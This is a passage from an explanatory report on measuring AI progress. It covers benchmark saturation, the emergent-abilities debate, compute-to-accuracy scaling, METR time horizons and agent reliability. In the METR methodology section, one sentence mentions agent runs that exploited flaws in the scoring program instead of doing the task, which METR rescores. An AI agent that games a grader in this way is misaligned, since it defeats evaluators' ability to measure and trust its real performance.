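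Researchers can remove the floor by subtracting the guesser's score and dividing by the gap between that score and 100%. Guessing then counts as 0% and a perfect score as 100%. With four options, guessing scores 25%, so a raw score of 40% becomes 20% and a raw score of 55% becomes 40%. A model that moves from 40% to 55% doubles its margin over guessing, although its raw score rises by only three-eighths.

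The ceiling is harder to remove, because nobody knows exactly where it is until someone checks the answer key. Krajewski and colleagues note that several popular benchmarks contain ambiguous or mislabelled questions, and they offer a version of their formula with a ceiling below 100%. Such mistakes hide progress near the top, as an imperfect grader does. If a test has no multiple-choice options and its key is wrong on 5% of the questions, halving a model's true error rate from 2% to 1% lowers its measured error rate only from 6.9% to 6.0%. A model that scored 98% on this test must have reproduced some of the key's mistakes, perhaps because the key was in its training data.

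### Saturation and replacement tests

Once scores are close enough to the ceiling, a test stops separating the best models, and researchers call it saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) gives two conditions for saturation: the top models must be statistically indistinguishable, and their scores must be near the highest observed on the test. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls it stagnation. For example, five models would be stagnating if they all scored 60% because they failed the same hard questions, and the test still had plenty of room for higher scores. A test on which models reach human level isn't saturated as long as some models still do measurably better than others.

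SWE-bench, in which models fix real problems in open-source software, was close to this state by the spring of 2026. According to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), the top five models were within 1.3 percentage points of each other. On SWE-bench Verified, a widely used version with 500 tasks, that gap would be six or seven tasks. A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1.8 points from chance alone, so the five could not be ranked reliably. The same models were 9.1 points apart on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 26.4 points apart on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions.

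These spreads don't show that the models were more alike at programming than at science. If one model's odds of success are twice another's, the stronger model leads by 17 points when the weaker one scores 50%, but by only 2.4 points when the weaker one scores 95%. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* predicted that the top five models would stay within 2 points of each other on SWE-bench up to December 2026 while differing by more than 5 on GPQA, and proposed treating that pattern as confirmation of saturation. Under the stricter definition in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, the pattern would show saturation only if the scores were also near the ceiling.

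*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, summarises an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which had high or very high saturation. The rate was 54.5% among benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% among those less than two years old. The difference was not statistically significant, so a benchmark's age is a poor guide to whether it is saturated.

Developers respond by moving to harder tests, which interrupts the series of comparable scores. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that several leading models had scored above 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, by August 2026. The developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no score on MMLU or on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and favoured newer tests such as GPQA Diamond and Humanity's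 Last Exam. Indian developers report their strongest results on the two older tests, so readers cannot compare those results with those of the latest American models. A missing score doesn't prove that a test is saturated, since a developer may also leave it out because of its cost or because the result was unflattering.

Switching to a harder test can distort a trend. Suppose a model's odds of answering a question correctly double with each release, and the first three releases score 70%, 82% and 90% on the old test. The developer then adopts a harder test, on which any model's odds are one-fiftieth of its odds on the old one. The next three releases score 27%, 43% and 60%. Progress seems to slow from 12 points per release to 8, then reverse with a 63-point drop, then resume at 16 and 17 points, even though the rate of improvement never changed.

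The choice of replacement adds its own bias. Benchmark designers look for questions that current models get wrong, so scores on a new test usually start near the floor and are about to rise steeply. The newest tests therefore tend to show rapid progress while the oldest show very little. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) tracked the best score to date on each major benchmark from 2020 to 2025 and found that different benchmarks passed 90% at different times. To link an old test to a new one, researchers need models that have been tested on both. They use the same kind of overlap to build indexes that combine many benchmarks.

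### The dispute over emergent abilities

The flat start of the S-curve caused a long argument. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues defined "emergent abilities" as abilities that are absent in small language models but present in large ones, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the small ones. On some tasks, such as arithmetic, models scored near zero up to a certain size and then improved abruptly. This worried safety researchers, because a larger model might acquire a dangerous ability without warning.

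In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo offered a different explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* According to Quanta Magazine, the idea began when Schaeffer, then a Stanford graduate student, noticed that a model's performance seemed to change with how researchers measured it. A language model writes one token (a short piece of text, such as a word or a digit) at a time. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, each digit is one token, and the model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability *p*^5.

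| Digits right | Average wrong digits per answer | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.03% |
| 40% | 3 | 1.0% |
| 60% | 2 | 7.8% |
| 80% | 1 | 33% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

Per-digit accuracy rises in equal steps, while the share of correct answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. The first model in the table would almost certainly score zero on a 100-question test, which would make the ability look absent.

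Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by asking four models in the GPT-3 family to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted only exact answers, performance on four- and five-digit answers jumped as the models grew. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the right one. By this measure, performance improved steadily as the models grew. When they generated more test questions, they also found that even the smallest model got some answers exactly right.

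Schaeffer and colleagues found the same pattern in published results. BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, uses 39 preferred metrics, but over 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had identified on it appeared under just two of them. One gives credit only if the output matches the target exactly, and the other only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option. They could also produce jumps deliberately. They trained small networks to reconstruct images, and the errors shrank steadily as the networks grew. When they counted a reconstruction as successful only if its error fell below a cutoff, success appeared suddenly.

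All-or-nothing scoring is still reasonable when only an exact answer is useful. An accountant can't use a total with one wrong digit, so for her the jump in exact answers is a real jump in usefulness. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that someone tracking accuracy on individual digits could have anticipated the jump. They explicitly left open the possibility that language models have emergent abilities, and claimed only that some reported ones appeared to be products of the analysis.

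Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) replied in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that some thresholds remain when the metric changes. They trained more than 30 models and plotted performance on twelve datasets against training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the text in its training data. On eight datasets, performance improved steadily as loss fell. On MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, models did no better than chance until loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. For MMLU and C-Eval, the threshold also appeared when the researchers plotted the probability that a model gave to the correct option, which can rise by any amount.

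Du and colleagues disagree with Schaeffer and colleagues partly over the Brier score, a smoother measure under which the jumps of one model family, Google's LaMDA, had vanished. For each question, the score adds up the squared differences between the probability a model assigns to each option and the ideal, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest, so lower is better. On a four-option test where each letter is correct equally often, a model that always puts 100% on option A averages 1.5, and one that always puts 25% on each option scores 0.75, although neither model's answers depend on the questions. Du and colleagues conclude that an improvement from 1.5 to 0.75 doesn't count as progress on the task, and that a smooth line in that range can hide a threshold.

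In their own results, performance climbed gradually rather than abruptly once loss fell below 2.2. A forecaster who had seen only models with higher losses would still have missed the improvement, because MMLU accuracy for those models was flat at 25% and extrapolation would have kept it there.

Critics also questioned how Schaeffer and colleagues had counted jumps on BIG-Bench. Their emergence score divides the total rise in performance by the size of a typical step between models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total rise is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the emergence score is 8.5, which was too low to count as emergence even though the last step is 70 points. The survey adds that jumps persist on several tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic script,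 regardless of the metric.

Later experiments looked for jumps during training. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random starting values. On an addition task, they fell into two groups, one that had learned the skill and one that had not. The groups remained distinct when the researchers replaced exact matching with a continuous metric, the model's loss on the worst token in the answer. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, including the vocabulary a model uses.

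Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) identify a cause in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They studied Pythia, a family of small open models with many versions saved during training, using ten training runs at each of five sizes. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability it gave to the correct number stayed tiny for much of training, then leapt between one saved version and the next. The leap coincided with a change in attention, which determines which earlier tokens the model uses to predict the next one. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns into the version saved just before the leap, that version could do most of the task. The timing varied randomly between runs, but larger models learned the skill earlier on average, and all ten runs learned it at each of the two largest sizes.

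This is good evidence that a sudden gain can be real, because the probability of a single token is not scored as all-or-nothing. But the evidence comes from jumps during the training of very small models, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues discussed differences between finished models of different sizes. The two findings are also compatible. If a benchmark tests a thousand skills and a model acquires each one suddenly but at a different time, its average score will rise smoothly. A smooth curve for the whole benchmark is therefore weak evidence that any particular skill on it, such as a dangerous one, will improve gradually.

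Performance on individual tasks remains difficult to forecast. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale, and concludes from several studies that a careful choice of metric makes results on the rest less erratic but still irregular.

### From training compute to accuracy

Fogelson and colleagues extend the arithmetic of Schaeffer and colleagues into a formula that connects accuracy to training compute. A model's loss on a token, *L*, is roughly the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, so that probability is e^(−*L*). If a correct answer requires *T* correct tokens and the tokens are independent, the model succeeds with probability e^(−*LT*). Scaling laws, which are regularities that researchers have observed across many training runs, say that loss falls as a power of training compute, *C*, so that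 *L* = *A*·*C*^(−*α*), where *A* and *α* are constants. Putting these together gives

accuracy = exp(−*A*·*C*^(−*α*)·*T*).

When *LT* is small, e^(−*LT*) is close to 1 − *LT*, so the error rate is approximately *LT*. A model with a loss of 0.001 per token on answers of 100 tokens would fail about 10% of the time (9.5% exactly). Halving the error rate therefore means halving the loss, which takes about 90 times the training compute under the 2022 "Chinchilla" scaling law. The next table applies the formula to a model that starts with *LT* equal to 2.

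| Training compute | *LT* | Accuracy | Error rate | Relative error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 13.5% | 86.5% | – |
| 90 | 1 | 36.8% | 63.2% | 27% |
| 8,100 | 0.5 | 60.7% | 39.3% | 38% |
| 729,000 | 0.25 | 77.9% | 22.1% | 44% |
| 66 million | 0.125 | 88.2% | 11.8% | 47% |
| 5.9 billion | 0.0625 | 93.9% | 6.1% | 48% |

Accuracy plotted against the logarithm of compute follows a Gompertz curve, a lopsided S-curve that is steepest at 37% accuracy and flattens out more slowly than it rises. Each row multiplies compute by the same factor and halves the loss, so the curve's shape comes entirely from how accuracy depends on loss.

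Krajewski and colleagues tested a formula of the same form on real benchmarks, fitting the constants separately for each one and removing the guessing floor where there was one. They used smaller training runs to fit the formula, then predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 points on GSM8K, the worst case. That is impressive, but if halving the error rate takes 90 times as much compute, a factor of 6.7 is less than halfway to one halving on a log scale. The test supports using the formula for short-range forecasts, but it doesn't show whether the formula holds over the millionfold increases in the table.

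Several of the formula's assumptions are doubtful. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that tokens aren't independent. A model that reasons at length can correct its mistakes, so one wrong token doesn't always make the answer wrong. An early misunderstanding can also make everything after it wrong. If these effects were the same for all models, they would only change the effective value of *T*, and halving the loss would still halve the error rate. But if better models correct a larger share of their mistakes, errors will fall faster than the formula predicts.

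Inferring accuracy from loss is also less reliable than it looks. Training loss is an average over all kinds of text, while *L* in the formula is the loss on the answers to particular questions. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with identical training loss can differ substantially in task performance. Du and colleagues found that models with equal loss performed equally well, but those models had the same training data, architecture and division of text into tokens. When Krajewski and colleagues predicted loss from compute and then accuracy from loss, their errors were about three times as large as when they predicted accuracy directly.

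The factor of 90 is best read as the increase in compute needed to halve a model's error rate on a benchmark by enlarging only the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers now also improve models by training them further on tasks with feedback and by letting them reason for longer before they answer. Krajewski and colleagues warn that later training can change accuracy in ways their law doesn't cover. A laboratory that uses these methods may therefore halve the error rate with far less than 90 times the compute.

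### When cheaper models catch up

The formula can also be used to estimate how quickly cheaper models catch up with expensive ones. Fogelson and colleagues compare a leading developer, whose spending on training triples every year, with one whose budget is fixed. They estimate that better hardware gives both developers 1.36 times as much compute per dollar each year. Better algorithms and data also make each unit of compute worth 2.8 times as much each year. Effective compute, which takes all these gains into account, thus grows about 11.4-fold a year for the leader and 3.8-fold for the other developer. If halving the error rate takes 90 times the effective compute, the leader needs about 1.8 years and the other developer about 3.4.

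Suppose both start with an error rate of 20%:

| | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's error rate | 3.1% | 0.47% | 0.011% |
| Fixed-budget developer's error rate | 7.1% | 2.6% | 0.33% |
| Gap in accuracy | 4.1 points | 2.1 points | 0.3 points |
| Ratio of error rates | 2.3 | 5.4 | 30 |
| Gap in orders of magnitude of error | 0.37 | 0.73 | 1.47 |

The gap in accuracy grows at first and then closes, as it must on any bounded metric, because both developers' scores climb towards the same upper limit. The last row uses the base-10 logarithm of one divided by the error rate. Engineers call this the number of nines of reliability, so an error rate of 10% is one nine, 1% is two, and 0.1% is three. This metric has no upper limit and rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, so the leader gains more than the other developer each year and the gap grows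 steadily.

Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers. One checks the code at regular intervals and would hardly notice the difference between the models after 20 years, because the cheaper model would fail her about once in 300 attempts and the expensive one almost never. The other wants to delegate the longest possible piece of work. If the length he can delegate grows in proportion to the number of steps per error, he could give the expensive model jobs about 30 times as long.

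The gap between the two developers can shrink to zero even on a metric with no upper limit, where both scores keep rising forever. Fogelson and colleagues show that, for metrics whose growth is regular enough in the long run, the threshold is the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The gap settles at a constant if the metric grows exactly that fast and shrinks to zero if it grows more slowly. The number of nines grows faster, so the gap persists.

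The result depends on both developers' compute continuing to grow as described. If the leader could no longer afford to increase its spending, its lead in nines would stop growing, though it wouldn't disappear. If the leader kept its best algorithms secret, the other developer would take longer to close the gap in accuracy. Fogelson and colleagues argue that the gap would still close eventually, as long as some improvements continued to spread.

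Catching up eventually can also be too late to matter. A government that awards a contract each year to the highest-scoring model will always choose the leader, however small its margin, if the measurement is precise enough to detect it. The opposite concern applies to some dangerous abilities. If most of the harm becomes possible once a model can reliably guide a novice through making a weapon, the date when cheap models reach that level matters more than further improvement by the leader.

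No existing benchmark could track the two developers' progress in nines for long, because a real test limits that metric too. If the answer key is wrong on 5% of the questions, even a perfect model has a measured error rate of 5%, or 1.3 nines. On a flawless test with 500 questions, the two developers' models after 20 years would miss about 1.6 questions and 0.06 questions on average. Most of the time the leader would score 100% and its rival would miss at most two questions, so an observer couldn't tell that the rival's error rate was 30 times as high.

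## From errors per step to length of task

A longer task gives a model more chances to fail, so a small fall in the error rate per step can greatly increase the length of task it completes. Suppose a task has *n* steps, the model gets each one wrong with probability *e*, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task. As with flawless responses, the probability of success is (1 − *e*)^*n*. The model therefore succeeds half the time when the task has ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *e*) steps.

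| Step error rate | 50% length | Success on 10-step tasks | Success on 100-step tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 steps | 11% | under 0.001% |
| 10% | 7 steps | 35% | 0.003% |
| 5% | 14 steps | 60% | 0.6% |
| 2.5% | 27 steps | 78% | 8% |
| 1.25% | 55 steps | 88% | 28% |

When *e* is small, ln(1 − *e*) is close to −*e*, so the 50% length is roughly 0.69/*e* and doubles whenever the step error rate halves. Cutting the step error rate from 20% to 10% adds between three and four steps, while cutting it from 2.5% to 1.25% adds 28. If these models are tested only on 10-step tasks, progress appears to slow down in the later rows, but on 100-step tasks it appears to speed up.

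In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same formula to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. Suppose the 50% length doubles every year, starting from a single step. Step accuracy must then rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%, so its yearly gains shrink from 21 points to 2. Gains on a test of single steps can therefore shrink while task length grows exponentially. Sinha and colleagues add that employers often pay people for their time, so task length may reflect economic value better than step accuracy does. That argument is weaker for work made up of many short, separate jobs, where a mistake in one does not spoil the others.

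### The half-life model and the success threshold

Succeeding half the time is a low standard for most work. For any success threshold *s*, the task length in steps is ln *s* / ln(1 − *e*), where *e* is the error rate per step, so the ratio between the lengths at two thresholds doesn't depend on *e*. The 50% length is always about 3.1 times the 80% length and 69 times the 99% length, and all three double when *e* halves.

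Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps, so researchers need another unit of length. The research organisation METR uses human working time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it fits a curve to an AI agent's successes on tasks of various lengths and finds where the curve crosses 50% or 80%. (An agent is a model equipped with tools to carry out a task by itself.)

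In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a person would need for the task. The agent's 50% time horizon is then a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task. The predicted probability is the same whether one counts an hour's work as one task or as six ten-minute subtasks that must all succeed.

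The model also shows how long users with stricter standards would have to wait. The delay in the table below is the time from when agents' 50% horizon reaches a given length to when their horizon at the stricter threshold does. Ord used METR's original doubling time of seven months. METR's more recent estimate, for models released since 2023, is about 129 days.

| Success threshold | Horizon, compared with the 50% horizon | Delay if horizons double every 7 months | Delay if they double every 129 days |
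|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.1 times shorter | 11 months | 7 months |
| 90% | 6.6 times shorter | 19 months | 12 months |
| 99% | 69 times shorter | 3.6 years | 2.2 years |
| 99.9% | 693 times shorter | 5.5 years | 3.3 years |

Ord's evidence came from METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio of about 4 was close to the 3.1 that a constant failure rate predicts, given the noise in the data. Ord judged that a constant failure rate fitted the agents' results about as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two, though he ran no formal comparison. He inferred that long tasks are chains of subtasks and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to do better than a constant failure rate would predict. They completed about half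 the tasks at 1.5 hours, which would imply about 6% at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20% at that length.

### Is the failure rate constant?

Later results fit a constant failure rate less well. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's time horizon, reports that 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists newer values from METR's data file, as of October 2026. The ratios in the last column are calculated from these values.

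| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

Although each ratio is uncertain, all six are above 3.1. For example, the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5 to 61 hours, and METR first reported the horizon as 14.5 hours before correcting a statistical mistake in March 2026.

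In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate after another researcher fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data. Under this distribution, the probability of success on a task of length *t* is exp(−(*t*/*c*)^*k*), where *c* sets the scale and *k* the shape. The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1, falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. The estimates of *k* were about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people. With a *k* of 0.6, the 50% horizon is 6.6 times the 80% horizon, consistent with the table, and about 1,160 times the 99% horizon.

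Horizons at every threshold still double together under this curve if *c* doubles and *k* stays the same. According to Ord, *k* has changed little as models have improved. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days. These similar doubling times are evidence that the curve has kept its shape, but not that the failure rate is constant.

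Estimates at high thresholds depend heavily on the choice of curve. GPT-5.2's 50% horizon of 5.9 hours implies a 99% horizon of about 5 minutes if its failure rate is constant. A Weibull curve through both of its published horizons gives about 40 seconds, and a log-logistic curve, the kind METR fits, gives about 80 seconds. Fits to full sets of results can differ more, and Ord mentions a twentyfold difference between these two kinds of curve at 99%. METR publishes no 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

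The high ratios could reflect a falling failure rate, but they could also reflect differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length, which Ord had noted in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose an agent's error rate per step is 0.1% on half of all tasks and 5% on the other half, and never changes during a task. Its 80% length is then about 10 steps and its 50% length about 57, a ratio of nearly 6. The agent fails most of the hard tasks early, so nearly all its successes on long tasks are on easy ones. In a plot of success against length, its failure rate would therefore appear to fall as it worked.

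METR's results show that difficulty does vary in this way. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Difficulty for AI also doesn't rise steadily with the time a task takes people. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks from the agents' results and found that it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose steadily outside that range.

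In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that a plot of success against task length can't rule out a failure rate that rises within each task, if the curve has either of the two shapes researchers have fitted. With METR's log-logistic curve, a constant rate also remains possible whenever the 50% horizon is at least four times the 80% horizon, as it is for all six models in the table. Repeated runs of the same task give more information about how the failure rate changes. If an agent fails at a constant rate on a given task, it is as likely to complete both of two separate one-hour runs as a single two-hour run. The task length at which both runs succeed half the time should then be half the ordinary 50% horizon, however much difficulty varies between tasks. If the failure rate falls as a task goes on, starting again is riskier than carrying on, so that length should be less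 than half the ordinary horizon.

If a model must succeed on all of four runs, a constant failure rate implies a horizon four times shorter than for one run. Zhao cites an estimate from METR's data in which the horizon was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, which would suggest that the failure rate rises during a task. In Zhao's own analysis, no model showed a clearly falling failure rate. The five strongest models in METR's older data showed a rising rate. In the newer data, the evidence for a rise was mixed, and it disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks that METR had timed people doing.

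These results could have other causes. The method assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that runs fail independently. A fault in shared computing equipment could make runs fail together, which would look like a rising failure rate. Long tasks may also be harder per minute than short ones, for reasons unrelated to how long the agent has been working. Zhao concludes that researchers need to observe the same task at several lengths.

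*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) varies task length within families of similar tasks, across 10,664 runs. A constant failure rate fit the results better than a straight line or a threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success followed a threshold, with strong models staying nearly perfect up to a critical length and then failing. The kind of task mattered almost as much as the model. A constant failure rate is therefore a reasonable first guess for a particular model on a particular kind of task, but a poor one for a mixed collection of tasks.

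### Errors that breed errors

Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment to isolate one cause of failure on long tasks. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. A model with a constant step accuracy of 99% would have a 50% length of 69 turns. But Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group they tested, fell below 50% within 15 turns.

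The models became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the record of a model's earlier answers with one that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. Smaller models did worse than on the first turn even when the record was correct, so the length of the record was part of the problem. Adding errors reduced accuracy further. Very large models handled a long, correct record well, but errors still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text will tend to continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes.

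Models that reason before answering did not have this weakness. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were as accurate at turn 100 after a record of wrong answers as after a record of correct ones. Removing earlier turns from the record helped models that didn't reason. The effect thus depends on the model and how it is used, and a developer who removes it can help a model complete longer tasks even if its accuracy on the first step stays the same.

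Sinha and colleagues then gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Large models that answered without reasoning managed no more than six words. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, these lengths would imply step accuracies of 99.990% for GPT-5 and 99.814% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two models would then have scored less than 0.2 percentage points apart on a test of single steps, although GPT-5 could handle lists 18 times as long.

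Adding up numbers is much simpler than real work, in which an agent has many possible actions and often several correct plans. Agents doing real work can also notice and repair their mistakes, which the experiment's scoring did not reward. Suppose an agent makes an error on 5% of steps but repairs 80% of its errors before they do harm. Its effective error rate is 1%, and its 50% length rises from 14 steps to 69. If it learns to repair 90%, the length doubles to 138, though it makes as many errors as before. There is some evidence that models are learning to do this. METR's researchers read transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models adapted to mistakes much better, while older ones tended to repeat failed actions.

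### Consistency over repeated runs

An agent that succeeds on half its tasks may have a 50% chance on every task, or may always succeed on half of them and always fail on the rest. Researchers distinguish these cases by running each task several times. They write pass^*k* for the probability that all *k* runs succeed, and pass@*k* for the probability that at least one does. The next table compares an agent that has a 50% chance on every task with one that resembles GPT-5 near its time horizon. The second agent always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third, and solves the rest half the time.

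| | Even chance on every task | A third always, a third never, a third half the time |
|---|---|---|
| One run succeeds | 50% | 50% |
| Two runs both succeed | 25% | 42% |
| All eight runs succeed | 0.4% | 33% |
| At least one of eight succeeds | 99.6% | 67% |

METR's 80% horizon doesn't measure this kind of consistency. An agent could reach 80% by always solving the same four tasks in five.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents have become more reliable as they have become more accurate. They ran 15 models, released over 24 months, five times on each task from two benchmarks. They used 165 of the questions in GAIA, which require web browsing and work with files, and the 26 airline tasks that other researchers had verified in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. They also reworded instructions, simulated technical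 faults and asked agents how confident they were. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness to such changes, and predictability, which is how well an agent's confidence matches its results.

Accuracy rose steadily over the period, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can approach a task in more ways, so their runs vary more.

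This comparison also depends on the choice of metric. For a task that an agent solves in a share *p* of its runs, the consistency score is (2*p* − 1)². The score is 0 if the runs split evenly between success and failure and 1 if they all have the same outcome, so an agent that fails every task counts as perfectly consistent. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores, averaged over the two benchmarks. With five runs per task, two runs of the same task have different outcomes in a share 0.625 × (1 − score) of cases. The last two columns below are calculated from this formula.

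| Agent | Accuracy | Consistency score | Two runs disagree | A second run succeeds, given that the first did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least accurate | 16.7% | 0.80 | 13% | 63% |
| Middling | 50.3% | 0.55 | 28% | 72% |
| Most accurate | 80.0% | 0.85 | 9% | 94% |

The consistency score is nearly the same for the least and most accurate agents, because the least accurate one reliably fails most tasks. But for a user who has seen an agent succeed once, the chance that it succeeds at the same task again rises from 63% with the least accurate agent to 94% with the most accurate. Rabanser and colleagues chose metrics that do not rise automatically with accuracy because they wanted to study the nature of failures separately from their frequency. Their finding is therefore compatible with a large rise in the share of tasks that agents complete every time.

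The first version of the consistency score made agents look less consistent than they were, because it mistakenly gave zero to any task on which the five runs did not all agree. An agent that solved a task four times out of five now scores 0.36 on it. The main finding held after the correction, but it is still based on two benchmarks, with one set of tools for each.

Reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve quickly. In *New Paper*, their plain-language summary, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a straight line through their early reliability scores would reach 100% in about three years. They doubt that forecast because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the last. They accept in principle that reliability will stop mattering once accuracy is high enough, but think that agents working alone in high-stakes settings would need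 an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%.

The value of consistency depends on whether the user can check the result. A programmer with an automatic test can run an agent eight times and keep whatever passes, so she would prefer an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task, since eight runs will almost always produce at least one success. A company that lets an agent issue refunds without review gets only one attempt at each request, so it would prefer an agent that always succeeds on the same third of requests, provided the company can identify those requests in advance and send the others to its staff.

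## Task length measured in human working time

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, and its chart of horizons against model release dates may now be the best-known picture of AI progress. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, researchers and Wall Street investors study the chart for signs that the boom is speeding up or slowing down, and developers compete for the longest horizon.

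A two-hour horizon refers to the person's working time, not the model's. When agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people, but METR leaves their speed out of the calculation. A task must also be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one at the same time.

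### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR begins with a suite of tasks. The suite it used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take people from about a second to almost 30 hours. Each task has written instructions and a program that marks the result as a pass or a fail.

To find out how long each task takes a person, METR hires professionals, gives them broadly the same instructions and tools as the agents, and times them as they work as fast as they can. Each task typically gets about four attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For two times, this is the square root of their product, so one hour and four hours give a human time of two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times, often because too few people succeeded, and it used an expert's estimate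 instead.

The agent then attempts each task six to eight times, starting over each time. METR's staff look for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work, and rescore those runs.

METR then fits a logistic curve to the results. If *t* is a task's human time and *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, the odds of success are (*h*/*t*)^*β*, where *β* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the odds are even. The next table shows two invented agents with the same 50% horizon of four hours.

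| Human time | Success if *β* is 1 | Success if *β* is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 70% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 30% |

The first agent's 80% horizon is one hour. The second agent's is only 24 minutes, although it does better on the longest tasks.

METR gives less weight to tasks that are close variants of one another, so a family of nine similar tasks counts as much as three unrelated ones. It estimates the margin of error by repeating the calculation many times on random redraws of the task families, tasks and runs.

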